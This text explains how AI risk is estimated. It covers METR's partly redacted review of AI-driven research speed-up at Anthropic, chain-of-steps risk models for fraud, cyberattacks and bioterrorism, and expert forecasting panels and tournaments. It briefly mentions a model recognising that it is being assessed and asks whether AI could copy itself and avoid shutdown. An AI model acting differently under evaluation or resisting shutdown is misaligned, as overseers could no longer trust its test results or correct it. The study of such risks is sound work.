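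Anthropic's staff gave a much larger estimate in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also measured the speed of people's own work rather than the overall pace of research. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result.

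Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a twelvefold personal speed-up and a twofold speed-up in overall progress could both be real. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

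Cotra calls this very uncertain, and the result depends heavily on the square root. Under Cotra's assumption, labour would have to become nine times as productive to improve algorithms threefold. It would have to become about five times as productive if labour mattered twice as much as computing power, and 27 times if it mattered half as much. The rough match with the staff's 12 therefore only weakly supports either number.

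Kwa, a METR researcher, discusses a tighter limit, in a personal view that some colleagues dispute. If research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double output. Anthropic's researchers may now write code to test many more ideas but still find good ones at about the same rate.

### What the redactions hide from readers

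METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis but not METR's main reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though readers cannot check the details of that finding either.

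The same data can therefore give METR strong evidence and everyone else much weaker evidence, because an outsider learns only that METR reached a certain conclusion. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if there had been one and 10% if there had not. Its report should then multiply a reader's odds of a doubling by eight, even if the redacted data favoured a doubling by 100 to 1. In this case, the data may not have been that decisive even for METR, which notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

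Readers can still look for reasons to trust METR more or less. It took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably did not just find what it was looking for. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. However, METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free tokens, and it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

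Inside access sometimes reveals differences that outsiders could not see. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and included a plausible case that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

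*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an arrangement, announced in October, that lets METR researchers use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. This access should help METR check what Anthropic tells it, but readers will learn less if the most useful findings remain redacted.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in November for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted details could help other developers go faster. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee could check whether the redacted evidence supports the twofold estimate,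 and the public would have a second opinion on it from people Anthropic did not choose.

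## Risk models that turn test results into estimates of harm

How much harm to expect from an AI system depends on how many people want to cause harm, how often they try, how strong their targets' defences are and how much damage each successful attempt does, as well as on what the system can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which is a chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm, with a probability or quantity at each step.

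AI developers' safety policies mostly leave out the steps that link test results to harm. Under these policies, a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability and adds safeguards if the score passes a threshold. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this procedure never measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how far the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that official guidance, from both NIST and the European Union's code of practice, also treats capability tests as a main way to analyse AI systems.

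### Building a model from four factors

Take an invented example, in which criminal groups trick companies into paying false invoices. The scenario fixes who attacks whom, and how. The analyst then estimates four factors for a world without AI:

yearly loss = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

= 100 × 5 × 10% × $1 million = $50 million.

Suppose AI helps the groups write more emails, and more convincing ones, which multiplies the number of attempts by 1.5 and the chance of success by 1.3. The other two factors stay the same. The yearly loss becomes 100 × 7.5 × 13% × $1 million, or $97.5 million, compared with $50 million without AI. AI's contribution is the difference, $47.5 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines AI-enabled harm as this difference, added up across all the routes to harm.

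The extra attempts alone would add $25 million, and the better success rate alone would add $15 million. The other $7.5 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Murray and colleagues divide the increase between the two factors by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Since ln 1.5 is 0.41 and ln 1.3 is 0.26, the extra attempts account for 61% of the increase and the better success rate for 39%.

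An analyst can split the chance of success further. Suppose the criminals must reach the right employee (50%), deceive that person (40%) and move the money before the bank freezes it (50%), where each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked. The overall chance of success is then 10%. If AI raises the chance of deceiving the employee to 52%, the overall chance rises to 13%. Even perfect deception would raise it only to 25%, because the other two steps would still stop three-quarters of the attempts. A test of persuasion therefore provides evidence about one step, and the analyst can use the model to estimate how much that step could change the overall chance.

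Splitting an attack into narrow steps makes each step easier to estimate, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks. Each expert may imagine a different way of carrying out a step, so the combined estimates may not describe any attack that could actually happen. A detailed list of steps also omits routes that an expert's overall judgement might have covered.

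### How uncertainty compounds

Suppose we are 90% confident that each of the four factors is between a third of its estimate and three times its estimate. If all four were wrong by that much in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. Their variances add on a logarithmic scale, so the product of four equally uncertain factors has twice the spread of one, which makes it uncertain by a factor of 3², or nine. The $50 million estimate then has a 90% range from about $5.6 million to $450 million.

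That calculation depends heavily on the factors being independent. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the product would be uncertain by a factor of about 32. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume independence and seldom have good grounds for it. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Estimating the correlations is laborious because five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45.

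The mean loss is also higher than the median. If the median is $50 million and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the mean is about $122 million, because a few very large losses pull it up. Two analysts who agree on everything could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of more than two, if one reports the median and the other the mean.

These shortcuts work only for simple models, so other models need Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimated probability of losing more than $100 million is the share of runs with losses above that amount. More runs reduce the random error in this estimate but add no evidence about crime. Murray and colleagues take all the values in a run from the same expert, so that if an expert is pessimistic about several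 factors, those pessimistic values appear together.

### Getting numbers from experts

When records are missing, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to sway the group.

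Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts first estimate alone, then discuss their estimates in a meeting and estimate again. The organisers combine the second set of estimates. For each factor, the experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Discussion may bring the estimates closer together without making them more accurate, since the experts may all lack the same information.

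The organisers then fit a distribution to each answer. For quantities such as money, they use one whose mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6,

where a and b are its lower and upper limits and m is its most likely value. If a successful fraud most likely costs $1 million but could cost anything from $0.2 million to $7 million, the mean is $1.87 million, nearly twice the best guess.

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) sorts risk analyses into six levels by how they treat uncertainty. The table applies these levels to the fraud example, with invented figures for level 5.

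| Level | What the analyst provides | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | AI could help invoice fraudsters |
| 1 | The worst case | Every attempt succeeds, at the largest loss imaginable |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit | The highest loss that experts take seriously |
| 3 | A best estimate | $50 million a year |
| 4 | One curve giving the probability of each size of loss | A 5% chance of losing more than $450 million |
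| 5 | Several curves, showing how far experts or data sources disagree | One expert puts that chance at 2%, another at 12% |

Much of the public argument about AI takes place at levels 0 and 1, where nobody can compare a danger with the cost of preventing it. A level 3 estimate allows that comparison but doesn't show the uncertainty. A level 5 estimate also shows whether a middling probability reflects agreement among experts or a split between alarmed and unworried ones.

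### From hacking benchmarks to dollars

In a study published by the research organisation SaferAI in December 2025, Murray and colleagues applied these methods to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help, using crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies. A specialist then reviewed each model. To test the review process, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer would catch large errors, but the test covered only one reviewer and one model.

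They then linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For a given step, the organisers asked experts to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to complete the step. The experts did this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their estimates form a curve relating benchmark performance to the probability of success, which analysts can use for new AI models without asking the experts again.

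No data connect a Cybench score with a criminal's success rate, so the curve is based entirely on judgement. Some of the links between test scores and success rates are also remote. For example, neither benchmark tests how well AI deceives people, although deception is central to phishing.

Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in the roles of five invented specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

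For the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so three estimates that are each 70% lower give a product 37 times smaller. Some of the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were more than ten times the simulated ones. There are no outcomes to check either group's estimates against, so the comparison can't show which group is right. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is circular, particularly if a model can recognise that it is taking part in an assessment.

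With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine models, and the increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. It fell in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder attackers who were already skilled. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the fraud example, narrowing the range of losses from $0.2–7 million to $0.5–1.5 million would cut the mean from $1.87 million to $1 million. At least part of the apparent reduction in risk therefore comes from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider the models more suitable for comparing risks and setting priorities.

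Murray and colleagues also expect their method to understate extreme losses. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, and people find it hard to account for rare disasters when estimating an average. Suppose 99 out of 100 successful frauds cost $0.5 million each and the other costs $50.5 million. The average is $1 million, but an expert who has seen only ordinary cases would estimate $0.5 million and miss half of the expected loss. They recommend modelling such extremes separately, and suggest that decision-makers may find the probability of exceeding a given loss more useful than the average.

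Other simplifications probably make the estimates too high. The models assume that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI system and that defenders do not respond with better tools. But the estimates are based on older AI systems, the best of which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Murray and colleagues' estimates for AI that solves the hardest tasks on both benchmarks were significantly higher and are probably closer to the present situation.

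### The GovAI model of bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research organisation GovAI, applies the same kind of arithmetic to an event with no close precedent. It covers only individuals or very small groups who make a virus and cause an epidemic, and leaves out states and non-contagious weapons such as anthrax. These are its central assumptions, without and with AI:

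| Group | Number of people | Share able to make the virus | Would try in a given year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The model then removes the attackers who would be caught or stopped and gives each remaining attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. The resulting annual probability of such an epidemic is 0.15% without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% with it (0.15% to 13%).

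The table shows where the increase comes from. Before any arrests, the implied rate of attempts by capable graduates rises from 0.006 a year without AI (one every 167 years) to 0.13 a year with AI (about one every eight years). Attempts by biologists with PhDs only double, from 0.009 to 0.018 a year. The table also includes an assumption missing from the headline, that graduates and other people become twice as likely to try. If willingness stayed at its original level, the estimated risk with AI would be at least 40% lower. A critic who accepts every figure about skill can still reject the assumption about willingness and recalculate the risk.

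The roughly sevenfold increase from AI can be more certain than either probability, even though the two 90% ranges overlap. Much of the uncertainty concerns factors that are the same with and without AI, such as the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. An error in one of these would raise or lower both probabilities by the same proportion. The size of the increase still depends on the assumptions about skill and willingness.

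Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. These estimates are weaker support than a separate analysis with the same result would be, because the reviewers had seen the original figures and may have stayed close to them. The increase also depends on AI giving people the skills that the model assumes, and the nearest test, Active Site's trial, found no significant uplift on its core laboratory tasks.

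### When the capabilities arrived

Williams and colleagues asked people to estimate the overall risk of an epidemic directly, rather than build it up from parts. The experts' median rose from 0.3% to 1.5% for the virology test, but several of the 13 AI capabilities in the survey had a similar effect. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The fivefold increase is close to GovAI's sevenfold one, but the two studies are not fully independent, because GovAI used data from a forecasting survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run.

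Most of the experts expected these capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had matched the top virologists by April 2025 and had probably met a second threshold, for long answers to questions about biological threats.

The experts' figures fit together only if they thought early arrival unlikely. Let c be the probability that AI has the capability in time, and x the risk if it doesn't. Then

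0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × x.

Since x cannot be negative, c can be at most 20%. This rule need not hold exactly for group medians, but it should hold for each forecaster's own numbers. Once the capability had arrived, a forecaster with these numbers should have changed their estimate to 1.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey about Active Site's trial came after the virology result, but its median for 2028 was again 0.3% rather than 1.5%, even though it used a broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Its participants may have been more sceptical than the first group, or unaware of the virology result. They may also have decided that a written test is weaker evidence of real danger than the first group had supposed. Whatever the reason, the 1.5% is best read as the risk that experts in early 2025 expected if a model scored highly. It is weak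 evidence of how much risk the high score actually implied.

The estimates of how much safeguards would reduce risk are also conditional. A package of safeguards cut the median expert's estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase over the original 0.3%. One of its measures required developers to keep the most advanced models closed, so that nobody could download one and strip out its protections. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply if equally capable models are freely available.

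### Two older tests against outcomes

Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study was the first large-scale use of fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault to its possible consequences.

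In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found the method sound but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island.

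American power reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years with that one melt, a rate four times the study's estimate. But even if the estimate were exactly right, there would have been about a 22% chance of at least one melt by now. The record therefore doesn't refute the estimate, and it is consistent with the reviewers' view that nobody could state the risk precisely. The study did better at ranking dangers. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that worried regulators most, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve that the operators misunderstood.

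The Space Shuttle is a much clearer test. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At the managers' rate, NASA could have expected to lose one Shuttle in 270 years of daily launches.

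The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two were lost. If the risk of loss per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of two or more losses was about 39%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, that chance was about one in a million. The record overwhelmingly supports the engineers' estimate over the lower one, but it could not have shown whether the true risk was 1 in 60 or 1 in 100.

Estimates of the risk of AI-assisted epidemics are much harder to test this way. It would take about 350 years without such an epidemic to favour an estimate of 0.15% a year over one of 1.0% by 20 to 1.

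Parts of a model can be tested sooner. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before trials of AI assistance in hacking. One of their ransomware models predicts that, once AI solves all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. If they see no increase, the model needs revision, but an increase could have causes other than AI.

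### False precision and exposed assumptions

Critics say such models present guesses as measurements. Touzet and colleagues accept that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that more complicated models were worth building with such poor data, because extra detail can make a result look more accurate while making it more sensitive to weak assumptions. They also noted that a model omits any scenario nobody thought of, so its total may be only a lower bound.

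GovAI's central estimate of the added harm is about $100 billion a year, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy defines harm as severe. But the 90% range for yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000, or roughly $10 billion to $2.5 trillion at the same value per life. With a range this wide, a regulator could not rely on the central estimate alone to decide whether the harm is severe.

Supporters of numerical estimates reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make assumptions, which others can't check. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. In their own work, for example, the published steps show why the estimated risk of espionage fell and why the drop is not reassuring. A report that only called the risk "low" could have contained the same error without anyone noticing.

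This reply is a convincing case for building models and publishing their inputs, but it doesn't make the final number accurate. The nuclear reviewers likewise endorsed the method but rejected the stated uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models with different structures. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but the same ranking of safeguards, a government can still choose between the safeguards.

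Some decisions need very little precision. In the fraud example, suppose a $10 million control would halve the criminals' success rate. The control would pay for itself if yearly losses would otherwise exceed $20 million. With the ninefold uncertainty calculated earlier, the chance of that is about 75% without AI. If AI raises the central estimate to $97.5 million and the uncertainty stays ninefold, the chance is about 88%. The companies can reasonably buy the control in either case.

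## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments on AI

Analysts can build a risk model only if they can list the steps that lead to a harm. For broader questions, such as when AI will outperform most professionals or whether it will kill a tenth of humanity, researchers usually ask a panel for the probability of the whole outcome. The answer depends on who sits on the panel, how the organisers word the question and how they combine the replies, so two careful panels can produce very different numbers even when they largely agree about AI.

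### How a panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament, which doesn't show that they can forecast AI over decades. Some members skip surveys. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), for example, summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

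Every forecasting question needs a rule for deciding its outcome, and small details of the rule can matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

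The institute usually reports the median answer, which describes a typical member's view but ignores how extreme the highest answers are. If five people give 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the median is 1%, but the mean is 5.2% because it gives more weight to the worried minority.

A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. For most quantities, LEAP asks each person for a central forecast and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues could therefore split the total variation into uncertainty within each person's forecast (49%) and disagreement between people (51%). The disagreement was very wide on some questions. For example, a quarter of the experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

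### Rewarding honesty about distant outcomes

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only once the outcome is known, so it is little help with questions about 2100. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts instead. The organisers divide forecasters with good track records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and the closest predictions earn the largest prizes.

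Suppose forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A forecaster could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, everyone could win by saying zero. But if everyone knows that at least one participant always models the question seriously, and expects serious modelling to lead to similar answers, the best way to match that participant is to do the modelling too.

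Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes they could check. Forecasters randomly assigned to this method were about as accurate as those paid according to an ordinary scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. In another study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their likely effect on deaths from COVID-19.

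Under reciprocal scoring, someone who believes a risk is 5% but expects the other group to say 0.5% scores better by saying 0.5%. Forecasters may also ignore good evidence that others are unlikely to have seen. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But even a large team doesn't protect against an error that both groups share. Reciprocal scoring can give people a reason to work hard on a question about 2100, but it can't show that their answers are calibrated. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore recommends using such measures to supplement ordinary accuracy scores.

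### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether debate would bring forecasters' estimates closer together. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) assembled 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to estimate dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams and revised their numbers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%, a gap that months of discussion barely narrowed.

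In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. (The median LEAP expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.) These were the median answers:

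| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

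The sceptics and the worried group agreed that very capable AI was likely this century, and they gave similar odds of severe harm (a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction) in the next thousand years. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

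Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The institute also found that the worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary replied that this might reflect the group's position more than a preference for such arguments. A sceptic can point to the historical record, but someone who predicts a break with that record needs a theory of why the break will happen.

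The institute chose participants because they disagreed, and it found the worried group through its funder's staff and the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. The 20% is therefore not a good measure of what AI experts typically think.

### Finding near-term questions that matter

The collaborators also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, they expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. They expected to learn even less from economic growth and most advances in AI capability, which people often argue about.

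A near-term question is useful if its answer is likely to change a long-range forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and a 10% chance of some warning event by 2030. The forecast would rise to 5.5% if the event happened and fall to 0.5% if it did not. Learning which happened would improve the forecaster's expected Brier score by

c(1 − c)(a − b)²,

where c is the probability of the event, and a and b are the forecasts with and without it. Here that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.000225. Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would improve the expected score by 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the question is worth about 2.3% of the maximum. An event that would raise the forecast to 50%, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, is worth about 0.24%. Dramatic events can therefore be poor questions if they are too unlikely.

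In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) call this usefulness the value of information and also express it as a percentage of the maximum. To find good questions, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and named events that would change it substantially. The interviewer could then suppose that one of these events had happened and ask what would matter next, producing a tree of conditional forecasts.

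McCaslin and colleagues wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters compared a selection of them with ten popular questions from forecasting websites. Among questions with outcomes known by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, while a well-known bet on when a computer will pass the Turing test scored 0.27%.

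Even the answer to the best near-term question would leave these superforecasters almost as uncertain about 2100 as before. The scores also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be wrong. For example, the median forecast of an epidemic in 2028 did not rise as expected after AI matched the top virologists, although the later survey had different participants. Building the trees also takes a lot of work. AI might eventually do it, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the abilities AI forecasters have yet to demonstrate.

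### What the continuing panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's eighth survey, from April and May. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree, the median expert expected it to happen by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

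A headline could easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050". But the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 80% × 50%, or 40%. It passes 50% in the late 2050s. (This calculation is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

Asking the same people again shows how their views change. In 2025, and again nine months later, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Some narrower forecasts became outdated much faster. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests would reach 3.4 hours by the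 end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had already published one of 3.1 hours.

The ninth survey covered risks and the tenth covered benefits. Many questions asked for separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. These were some of the median experts' forecasts:

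| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

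An AI-caused catastrophe here means one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about much smaller disasters, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts here, although they were far less worried than experts about extinction in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

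The question with the 62% forecast has two thresholds of very different severity. At the value per life used in GovAI's bioterrorism model, $100 billion is equivalent to about 12,000 deaths, over 200 times the death threshold. The forecast can be high because a death toll on the scale of a single train crash would be enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the benefits in the table. The median expert expected deaths from the three diseases, which were about 2.5 million in 2023, to fall 80% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 34% if it is slow. Some experts doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would matter much soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. In the rapid scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about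 2% a year recently. But in most scenarios, the median forecast of average life satisfaction worldwide barely rose, from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040.

These forecasts allow benefits and risks to be compared in lives saved and lost. An eight-percentage-point increase in the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people means more than 64 million additional expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million lives a year from the three diseases would take about 56 years to offset that. The comparison is crude and leaves out most of the possible benefits, including longer lives. But it shows why listing benefits or dangers isn't enough to decide whether rapid progress is desirable.

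The gap between the two columns also combines the effect of faster AI progress with the effects of conditions that may accompany it. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even while believing that masks save lives. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be more likely in a world with weak regulation or intense competition between countries, either of which could also raise the risk of catastrophe. To isolate the effect of AI progress, the institute would have to ask people to hold everything else constant.

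### A percentage that was not a probability

We can combine the forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one estimate only if we know how likely each scenario is. LEAP's first survey seemed to provide these probabilities. According to the original version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would most closely match progress by 2030, and a 28% chance that the slow one would.

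But as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute had actually asked what percentage of LEAP members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. The answer is a forecast of a vote share, not a probability. Someone can be 90% sure that a candidate will win an election and expect that candidate to get only 55% of the vote.

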